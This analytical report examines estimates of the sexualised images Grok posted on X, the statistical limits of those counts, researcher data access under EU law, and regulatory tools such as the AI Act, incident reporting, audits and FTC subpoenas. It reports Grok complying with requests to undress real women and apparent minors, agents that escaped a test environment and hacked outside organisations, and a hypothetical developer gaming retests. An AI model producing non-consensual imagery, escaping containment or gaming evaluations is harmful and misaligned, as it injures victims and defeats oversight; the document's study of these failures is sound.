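In December 2025 X added a one-click feature for editing pictures with Grok. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask the chatbot to put her in a bikini, and Grok posted the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that an abuser previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the fake in private and then distribute it somewhere else. On X, one public reply did all of this. Because the results were public too, anyone with enough data from X could count them.

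On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users. About a week later, it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app and website.

### Three million images, give or take

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the main estimates, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts used to calculate them. The last column applies the formula above.

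| | Images in the sample | Share | Estimated total | 95% sampling error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | about ±30,000 |
| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | about ±4,500 |

For the larger figure, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/20,000), or 0.0034. Multiplying this by 1.96 and by 4.6 million gives a margin of error of about 30,000, or 1% of the estimate. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its margin of error is almost 20%, giving a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

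Classification errors matter more than sampling error. CCDH used AI to help sort the images. If its software recognised 99% of sexualised images but also flagged 10% of the others, correcting for those errors would reduce the total by about 150,000, five times the sampling error. False alarms could distort the estimate for images of children much more because such images are rare. Software that wrongly flagged one image in 400 would produce about 50 false alarms in the sample, half of the 101 images counted. A person could remove the false alarms by checking those 101 images, but would have to look through the other 19,899 to find what the software missed.

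### The New York Times' lower figure

Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41% of the total. They ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. Their sample was 26 times as large as CCDH's. If it was random, its sampling error was about 6,000 images, yet the two estimates differ by 1.2 million.

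The newspaper's count covered nine days and CCDH's covered eleven, but the longer period added only about 200,000 images of any kind. A larger part of the gap comes from the newspaper leaving out men. The research group AI Forensics analysed a separate sample of Grok's images from late December and found that 81% of those showing someone in very little clothing showed women. If the same share applies to CCDH's 3 million images, about 2.4 million of them show women. After both adjustments, perhaps half a million images remain that CCDH's method counted as sexualised and the newspaper's deliberately cautious method did not.

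CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The bikini picture Musk shared of himself would seem to meet that definition, but the newspaper would have excluded it because he is a man.

Other researchers got results that differed even more. Converting each estimate to images per minute makes them easier to compare:

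| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Images per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 190 |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | about 140 |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | about 110 |
| Copyleaks, an AI detection company | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it watched | about 1 |

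TechSpot reported Oh's count of 6,700 images an hour. Copyleaks, whose figure appeared in Indicator, called its estimate conservative. It counted only what passed through the stream it was watching, and readers can't scale the figure up without knowing how much of Grok's output that was. It would be a mistake to average this estimate with the others or to treat it as evidence that they were exaggerated.

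### Definitions that change in the retelling

None of CCDH's three criteria concerns consent, but heise's *Analyses* described all the images as "deepfakes". The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, called about 3 million of them non-consensual. Many surely were non-consensual, since users were openly asking Grok to undress other people, but CCDH's sample can't show how many.

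The figure for children also changed when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reported the estimate as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. The true number could be 19,000, so "at least" is wrong. CCDH's definition also differs from the legal category, because whether a picture of a child in swimwear is criminal depends on the country, the pose and the context. A prosecutor who needs the number of illegal images would have to recount them under the relevant law.

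### AI Forensics' measurements before and after the restrictions

AI Forensics published its first figures on 5 January, more than two weeks before CCDH. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of 8,500 users. A Google model found people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of the images. Bouchaud then examined 100 images by hand and reported that they confirmed the fractions, though a sample that small can confirm such a figure only to within about ten percentage points.

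The model judged that 2% of the images showed someone aged 18 or younger, regardless of clothing. Bouchaud checked these images manually and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. That is less than a third of CCDH's share, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. However, the two groups looked at different weeks, and CCDH also counted sexual poses. Bouchaud's manual check would also have missed any teenager whom the model took for an adult.

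AI Forensics later repeated the measurement and found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026). This is better evidence of a change than a comparison of different groups' estimates, because the same organisation measured much the same thing twice. It doesn't show which change at X caused the fall, because the users had changed as well as the safeguards. Subscribers with verified accounts made 22% of the images before X introduced its paid restriction and nearly all afterwards.

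The improvement was also confined to X. On Grok's own website, AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found images and videos far more explicit than anything Grok had posted publicly. If some users moved there, the public figures would overstate the drop in harm, and nobody outside the company can calculate by how much.

### The Delft study

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology measured Grok's public images again after the restrictions, using a much narrower definition. A case counted only if a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about 2 million public conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image generated by Grok. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these.

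An open-weight AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations. One of the researchers read all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the total. Counting the model's flags without this review would have given 5.3%. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the confirmed share to 2.94%.

The narrow range of 2.94–3.05% reflects only the uncertainty about those 57 users. Two other sources of error are larger:

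- *Missed cases.* To check the model, three of the researchers labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. If even one in 100 unflagged conversations was a missed case, the 47,398 in the full set would contain about 470 more, which would raise the share to 4%. Checking 100 is too few to rule that out.
- *Missing pictures.* The 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared may have been worse than the rest, since users or X's moderators may have deleted those images for that reason. If every one of them was a case, the share would be 5.8%. That is very unlikely, but it sets an upper limit on the effect.

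The three researchers also disagreed about what they saw, and couldn't always tell whether a picture showed a real person or whether an edit had made it more intimate. Only one person checked the flagged conversations, which spared the others from disturbing material but made the result depend on that person's judgement.

The 3% figure and CCDH's 65% use different definitions, and Fontana and colleagues have no comparable figure from before the restrictions, so the lower number doesn't show that X had almost solved the problem. They do show that the abuse continued, with confirmed cases appearing throughout the five weeks and exceeding 6% of image conversations on one day.

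The study also found that the 1,526 cases came from 839 users and that the nine most active made a fifth of the requests, which a total alone would not have shown. Suspending those nine accounts might have prevented about 300 fake images in the sample, although some of the users would probably have opened new accounts. Most of the other users made only one request, so stopping them requires better safeguards in Grok itself.

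### What regulators did

Regulators acted before the estimated totals were published. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January 2026. On 8 January the European Commission extended an order for X to preserve its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026. On 12 January Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British media regulator Ofcom began an investigation into X. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. CCDH and The New York Times published their estimates on 22 January, after X had announced both of its restrictions. Individual images, victims' complaints and AI Forensics' early percentages were enough to start inquiries. A total matters more later, when a regulator has to decide how serious a breach was and whether the company's remedy worked.

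Those decisions have been slow. The Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act in early 2026, and Vergnolle was still waiting for its outcome on 3 December. She found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The order to preserve documents expires in less than four weeks unless the Commission extends it again. In October, Britain's Ofcom (2026) published an update on its own Grok investigation.

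In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In its IPO filing, SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed its new ban on systems that make such images, or only had to enforce its existing rules.

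### What companies report about private conversations

Outsiders could measure Grok's images on X because the chatbot posted them in public. Most chatbot conversations are private, including those on Grok's own app and website. Outsiders can usually see a private conversation only if a user shares it, and shared conversations aren't a random sample. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from Grok's image service and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. This finding shows what the service would produce, but not how people typically use it.

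In June, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) covered a report that put sexual and other "not safe for work" uses at "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Even if this figure is accurate, it is a poor measure of harm because it combines erotic fiction between consenting adults with fake nudes of classmates.

OpenAI has published more than most companies. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who then numbered around 800 million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations with Claude. Both figures measure what users tell or ask the chatbot, not how often its replies make things worse.

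Outsiders also can't check these figures because they have neither the conversations nor the software that classified them. At such low rates, small classification errors can greatly change the totals. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. If it missed half of the people at risk, the true number would be far higher. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably.

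The company also chooses what to measure and when to publish, so it can announce a 65% fall in bad replies after a successful update and publish nothing after an unsuccessful one. Three outside groups could publicly contradict X and each other about Grok, whereas the only figure for ChatGPT comes from OpenAI.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is the EU's main tool for opening platform data. Paragraph 12 entitles researchers, including those at nonprofits, to data that is already public on a platform. Paragraph 4 lets academics vetted by a national regulator request internal data. The Commission's detailed rules for these requests have applied since October 2025. Both routes cover only research on systemic risks in the EU. They apply only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has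 designated as very large online platforms or search engines.

X's treatment of two research projects shows how weak a right of access can be in practice. In late 2025 the Delft team applied under paragraph 12 to study the risks of Grok. They did not ask for anything private, but X refused. The researchers then set up ten accounts that repeatedly loaded Grok's public replies. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules and describe it as a last resort. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which also had not asked for anything private, was studying sexualised images on the platform. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked its research.

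The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for its misleading blue checkmarks. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed measures to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still trying to have the fine annulled, and Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the US government has applied to support its case. A researcher who was refused access in 2025 could therefore wait years for a final ruling, and the images she wanted to study would be gone by then.

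It is less clear whether Article 40 covers chatbots. Lawmakers wrote it for services that spread users' content to the public or search the web, and a private conversation with a chatbot does neither. AI Forensics wrote in January that Grok's website and apps fell outside the Act. Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three versions is either part of X or a system related to it, so X should have included them in its risk assessments. If the Commission agrees, researchers would have a good argument for requesting data on Grok too, but that argument wouldn't apply to a chatbot with no social network attached.

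ChatGPT might come under the Act as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search feature in 2025, far above the threshold. But that classification could still leave out conversations in which the chatbot never searches the web, which may well include conversations about suicide. A clear rule would extend Article 40 to chatbots with a comparable number of users, whether or not they search the web.

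### Summaries, donations and secure data rooms

Extending the law would not settle what researchers should receive. Few people would want a university to hold copies of their chatbot conversations.

*Privacy-preserving summaries* keep the conversations inside the company. Anthropic's system Clio, described in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and shows analysts only descriptions of the rest. This can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, such as a sudden cluster of conversations about a dangerous diet. But the same company runs the model, sets the minimum group size and decides what to publish. Clio may also miss rare harms because it discards small groups.

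A company can further protect the people included in published counts by adding random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy. If each person can change a count by at most one, the company might add noise with a typical size of 14. That would typically change a count of 1,500 harmful conversations by about 1%, but it would make a count of five meaningless. The technique therefore works well for common harms in widely used languages but poorly for small communities.

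*Donated conversations* come from users who agree to share them. A user exports her chat history, software on her device removes names, and she deletes anything she wants to keep private before sending the rest. Researchers have also offered free use of a chatbot in return for the conversations, and the public WildChat collection gathered about a million this way. Donations need nothing from the provider except an export button, so they are the only method in this group that a hostile company can't easily block.

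Donors, however, are not typical users. A man who makes fake nudes of his colleagues, for example, is unlikely to donate his conversations. Suppose 1% of users have harmful conversations, and they are one fifth as likely to donate as everyone else. Only about 0.2% of donors would be users who have such conversations, so the estimate would be about five times too low. Collecting more donations wouldn't correct this. Donations are better for studying how harmful conversations develop than for estimating how common they are.

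In *secure data rooms*, approved researchers work on a computer system that an independent body controls, and can take away only results that staff have checked. Statistical offices have long used such rooms for tax and health records. For chatbots, the independent body would draw a random sample of conversations itself, because a company that chose them could leave out the worst.

Suppose a data room holds a million conversations about health, and the provider's classifier has flagged 10,000 of them. Nurses read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find dangerous advice in 300. They also read 3,000 unflagged ones and find it in three.

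flagged: 10,000 × 300/1,000 = 3,000

unflagged: 990,000 × 3/3,000 = 990

The estimate is about 4,000 harmful conversations. Counting flags would have given 10,000, and checking only the flagged conversations would have given 3,000. The estimate of 990 harmful conversations among the unflagged ones is uncertain, because three cases in a sample of 3,000 are compatible with anything from about 200 to 2,900 in the whole unflagged group. The nurses should therefore spend more of their time on unflagged conversations, especially those that the classifier almost flagged.

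| | Can it give a total? | Who controls the data and definition? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public posts, as on X | Yes, for public outputs | Researchers, if they can collect the posts | Leaves out private use |
| Privacy-preserving summaries | Yes | Provider | Outsiders have to trust the provider |
| Donated conversations | No | Researchers and donors | Donors differ from other users |
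| Secure data room | Yes | Independent body and researchers | Expensive, and strangers read private text |

For serious harms such as encouragement of self-harm, only the data room gives a total that outsiders can trust. A yearly study of each large chatbot would probably be enough to check the provider's own figures. The provider could then publish those figures monthly, using the same definition as the study.

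### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts that they have never mentioned to anyone else. Even with the name removed, a conversation that describes an unusual job, a small town and a recent divorce can identify the person who wrote it. Conversations also contain the secrets of other people, who never consented to their use. Fear of being read may do more harm than a breach itself, because a teenager who believes that strangers might read her messages may stop writing them and have nobody else to talk to.

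One reply is that the conversations are already less private than they seem. Providers scan them automatically, let staff review some of them, and often train models on them unless the user objects. Refusing access to a few nurses bound by confidentiality mostly ensures that only the provider knows how often its product does harm, and it doesn't restore the user's privacy.

Sampling flagged conversations at a higher rate makes the estimate accurate, but it also exposes the most vulnerable people most often. In the example above, a flagged conversation has a one in ten chance of being read by a nurse, compared with one in 330 for an unflagged conversation. Advocates of access also tend to say that any one person's chance of being in the sample is tiny, which is true for most people but not for the flagged users, who have the most to lose.

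Privacy risks justify strict conditions on access, but not refusing it altogether. Software in the room can replace names and places before anyone reads the text. The readers can be health professionals, who already work with confidential records. The law should bar police, advertisers and employers from the room and punish anyone who tries to identify a user. It should also tell users plainly that such studies take place. A right to opt out would respect users' wishes, but it would bring back some of the bias found in donated data, so researchers would at least need to know how many people had opted out.

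Images need separate treatment because the person with the most at stake is usually not the user. A woman shown in a fake nude picture may want researchers to count it but not look at it. The Delft team ran its AI model on its own machines, sent no pictures to other companies, and published neither images nor detailed prompts. Other researchers could do the same and delete the pictures once they have checked the count.

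## Giving regulators evidence and the power to act on it

Researchers can count harmful outputs, but they can't make a provider change its product. A regulator can require changes if the law lets it obtain the provider's records, test the system and issue orders, and if its staff know how to use these powers.

### From complaint to repair

Suppose a helpline for victims of image abuse receives 60 calls in two months about fake nudes, and detection tools trace 45 of the pictures to Marlin 2. Its developer made both the app and the general-purpose model behind it, and offers both across the EU.

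The helpline can complain itself, because the AI Act gives this right to anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. It first has to find the right authority. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) divides the work according to who made the product:

| Product | Who enforces the marking duties and the Act's bans | Who enforces the duties on the underlying model |
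| --- | --- | --- |
| Marlin 2, where one company made the model and the app | AI Office | AI Office |
| A chatbot built into a very large platform, such as Grok on X | AI Office | AI Office |
| A start-up's app built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority | AI Office |
| A chatbot that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor | AI Office |

The Marlin complaint therefore goes to the AI Office, which has an online form for such complaints. The Office also runs a secure channel for whistleblowers, so an employee who has seen the developer's internal tests could tell investigators which documents to ask for.

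Next, the Office needs the power to demand those documents, because the developer has published only its claim that it blocks 99% of requests. A good demand would cover test results by language and type of request, the filter's error rates, the number of images made from uploaded photographs, and the complaints the company has received. The Office would then learn about the 12% failure rate on indirect requests and how long the developer has known about it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine. The Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

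The Office then has to test the system, because the company's figures may be out of date or too favourable. The Commission adopted rules for such evaluations on 20 July 2026, and these provide for access to models through programming interfaces, according to the law firm Sorainen. Suppose the testers send 400 new indirect requests with photographs of consenting adults, and 52 (13%) succeed. They should send some of the requests through ordinary accounts, as in tests of classifiers. National authorities can do this too, since EU product law lets them buy products under a cover identity.

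With that evidence, the Commission can require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A Commission spokesman described these as measures for extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For Marlin, a proportionate order might require the developer to disable editing photographs of people until fewer than 1% of unseen test requests succeed. The Office could check compliance with that order, but it couldn't easily check compliance with an order to "improve safeguards".

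The final check needs requests the developer has never seen. Suppose the developer reruns the Office's 400 requests and only four succeed. The Office then sends 400 new ones, and 36 (9%) succeed. The developer has mostly blocked particular wordings, and the fall from 13% to 9% could be due to chance. The Office should test again after the next update.

### Harmful outputs that break no rule

An authority can order a change only if the provider has broken a rule or, for the most capable models, if there is evidence of a serious systemic risk. A harmful output alone isn't enough. In the Marlin case, the authority can start from the December 2026 ban on systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without consent. The developer would probably argue that the ban doesn't cover a generator that usually refuses such requests, so the result might depend on how easily the test requests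 succeeded.

The AI Act gives an authority much weaker grounds for acting against a chatbot that tells people to stop taking prescribed medicines. The Act doesn't ban such advice, and the advice doesn't break its marking rules. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions public health, so the AI Office could argue that dangerous advice to millions of people poses a systemic risk. It would need evidence of harm on that scale, which only the provider or a secure data room could supply.

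Article 77 of the Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, a separate right to obtain documentation that companies keep under the Act, if the bodies need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough, they can ask a market surveillance authority to organise a test. But the right covers only high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, so these bodies will find little documentation to request before then.

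Image generators and general chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category. An equality body that investigates fake nudes of female politicians therefore can't use Article 77 to see Marlin's test results. It would have to rely on other laws or authorities. A data protection authority, for example, could use its own powers to investigate how the developer handles photographs of identifiable people. Lawmakers could close this gap by extending Article 77 to every provider of a publicly available generator.

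### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in dealings with the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

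Euractiv reported that the Commission wanted developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or answered informal questions.

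The question about monitoring is the most useful for finding harmful outputs. Uuk reports that in July the Office had told signatories of its Code of Practice that their monitoring duty can include analysing how people use a model. A company's answer could therefore show whether it counts its model's harmful replies at all.

The next known requests concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the Office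 had sent requests but didn't name the companies.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model's release. The exemption matters less for fake nudes and dangerous advice, which mostly come from released products.

As far as public reports show, the Commission has so far used only its power to request information from these providers, though it may have tested models without announcing it. It is investigating Grok's sexualised images under the Digital Services Act instead.

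### Reporting serious incidents

Regulators can't ask about problems they don't know exist, so incident-reporting laws require some developers to notify an authority of serious incidents. The EU requirement applies to models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice adds deadlines for the companies that signed it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require incident reports.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
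| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breach | "Critical safety incident": chiefly catastrophic harm, or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it | "Critical safety incident", with a similar focus |
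| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Publicity | Reports stay confidential | Reports stay confidential, with a yearly anonymised summary | Yearly report from a state office |

Which incidents a developer must report matters more than how quickly it must report them. Suppose Marlin's users make 20,000 fake nudes of real women in a month. Many of the women suffer, but the images don't kill anyone or cause $1 billion in damage, so the developer doesn't have to report anything in California or New York. In the EU, it might have to report serious harm to mental health or an infringement of fundamental rights within 15 days, but only if Marlin's model is classed as having systemic risk, and an image generator may not be.

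In a second case, a chatbot tells 60 people over a year to stop taking their heart medicine, and all of them end up in hospital. That exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the threshold applies to a single incident, and these injuries come from 60 separate conversations. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only certain kinds of event, such as help with making weapons, cyberattacks, and a model that evades human control, so bad medical advice wouldn't qualify even if it injured 1,000 people at once.

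Under the EU rules, each of the 60 cases could count as serious harm to health. But an AI provider can report a case only if it learns of the injury and suspects a link to its system, and a hospital may never ask why a patient stopped taking a drug. Regulators would need reports from doctors and poison centres as well as from providers.

A better law would have two triggers. A provider would report any single case of death, serious injury or sexual imagery of a child within days. For less severe harms, it would send the regulator monthly counts and raise an alert when a count is unusually high. The law should base that alert on how unlikely the count is to occur by chance, not on a fixed percentage increase. If a provider normally confirms 100 cases of dangerous advice a month, chance alone would produce 130 or more in only about two months out of 1,000, so a count of 130 should trigger an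 alert. But an alert set at 30% above normal would work badly for rare harms. If the normal level is four cases a month, chance alone would produce six or more, enough to trigger the alert, in about one month out of five.

### Incidents that companies don't report

OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how a provider can interpret a vague reporting trigger narrowly. In July, its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed in September that the company had filed no formal report on another case, in which agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. Independent security researchers had made that case public. OpenAI also didn't report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

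OpenAI may not have broken the law. It said the agents performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information on RubyGems, and it couldn't confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. The Act also doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be to require reporting. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

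These cases concern hacking, but a vague threshold creates the same problem for harmful outputs. Reporting an incident invites an investigation that a provider might avoid by staying silent. Regulators can reduce the incentive to stay silent by publishing examples of serious incidents, and by fining companies less if they report promptly than if a journalist exposes the incident.

Regulators can also estimate how many incidents they are missing. Suppose providers report 20 incidents in a year, while hospitals and charities report 30, six of which are also on the providers' list. Providers therefore reported a fifth of the incidents that outsiders found. If they also reported a fifth of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. This method assumes that the two lists are independent, but a widely publicised incident is likely to appear on both, so the real total is probably higher.

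### Independent audits

An auditor can check what an incident report can't show, such as whether the company recorded every complaint and whether its published test results match its internal ones. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

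A fairly small audit can uncover systematic under-reporting if the auditor chooses which complaints to read. If a company wrongly dismissed one in 20 serious complaints, an auditor who read 60 serious complaints at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was wrongly dismissed. If the company chose the 60 complaints, the auditor might find none.

The value of an audit also depends on what auditors have to check. If they only compare a company's conduct with its own framework for catastrophic risks, they could approve a developer whose chatbot regularly gives dangerous medical advice. Auditors looking for everyday harms would review a sample of user complaints, rerun published tests on the current version, and check the classifier's error rates.

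Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms choose and pay the firms that audit them each year, subject to rules on independence. Auditors who want next year's contract have the same reason to be lenient as evaluators selected by a company. Evidence from another industry suggests that regulators should choose the auditors instead. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants ordinarily hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

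Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed three things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than a chatbot's safety. But a regulator could copy all three changes for AI audits, with developers paying into the fund.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

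The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Office, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

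The FTC's power isn't limited to catastrophic risks, so it can cover many everyday harms. If Marlin's developer advertised that Marlin blocks 99% of harmful requests while its own tests showed indirect requests succeeding 12% of the time, the FTC could argue that the claim misled customers. To prove this, it would need the internal test results, which it could subpoena.

The FTC has less basis for acting against a company that makes no claims about safety. It can also act against unfair practices that cause consumers substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid, but it is less clear how this applies to a woman who appears in a fake nude and never used the product. Under its general powers, the agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It obtains an order, and the company faces penalties if it breaks that order. Because the agency chooses when to investigate, its investigations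 can't replace a duty to report every month.

### Too few people

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 EU budget. If each investigation took four people six months, the compliance team could complete about 17 a year if it did nothing else, while the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies.

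Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the Office should focus on the few providers of the most capable models. This makes sense for catastrophic risks, but it would leave many undressing apps and companion chatbots to national authorities. The European Commission acknowledges that enforcement also depends on whether member states give those authorities enough resources.

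Regulators can get help from the EU's Scientific Panel, which has up to 60 independent members, appointed in June 2026. The panel can request information and formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. But its members advise on general-purpose models and can't spend months on a national authority's case against a small app. EU countries could share one laboratory that tests image generators and chatbots, so that small countries like Malta and Luxembourg don't each have to hire a full technical team.

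### Confidential files and overlapping authorities

A regulator may hold a provider's test results, incident reports and usage figures for years without disclosing them. Some of that secrecy is justified. Companies also face limits on what they can see. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would let a company under investigation see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

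The helpline that reported Marlin needs much less than the full file. At the end of a case, the regulator should publish which version it tested, the number of requests and failures, what change it ordered, and the result of the second test. If a case lasts more than six months, it should publish an interim note. Other victims could then tell whether their pictures came from the faulty version, and researchers could check whether the problem returns.

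Dividing oversight among several authorities can also hinder enforcement. Suppose a start-up builds a companion app on another company's model, and the app encourages a user to harm himself. The AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority checks whether the app discloses that it is an AI and marks its outputs. A data protection authority covers the handling of the user's messages, and a consumer authority covers the app's advertising. No authority has clear responsibility for the harmful reply, and each may assume that another is dealing with it.

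The first authority to receive the complaint should therefore have to name a lead authority within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, and tell the person who complained. The lead authority would keep a shared file, so the start-up would have to supply its chat records only once.

### Fines and time limits

Providers of general-purpose models face the same maximum fines as providers that break the marking duties. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the 3% limit is €1.5 billion. Breaking one of the Act's bans can cost up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

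Small firms face the lower of the two amounts for breaching either the bans or the marking duties. A company with a turnover of €2 million that runs an undressing app would therefore pay at most €60,000 for leaving its images unmarked and €140,000 for breaking the ban. If half its turnover is profit, three months' profit would cover both fines. An order removing the app from the market would hurt the company more, although its owners could return under another name.

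A provider could also delete the report that proves what it knew about a breach while the Commission can still fine it. Under the draft procedure that Rijo describes, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. If a breach ended in 2026 and the Commission took one of these steps in 2030, it could still impose a fine in 2035. But companies that signed the Code have to keep their incident reports for only five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers should have to keep these reports for ten years, as they do their other safety records.

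### The cost to companies

Companies reasonably complain about duplicate reporting. A developer that operates in the EU, California and New York may have to describe the same event to three authorities, with different definitions and deadlines, while its engineers are still trying to fix the problem. Early reports will contain mistakes, and a company that fears a fine may report every trivial fault, making the important ones harder to find. Anthropic has also warned that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models.

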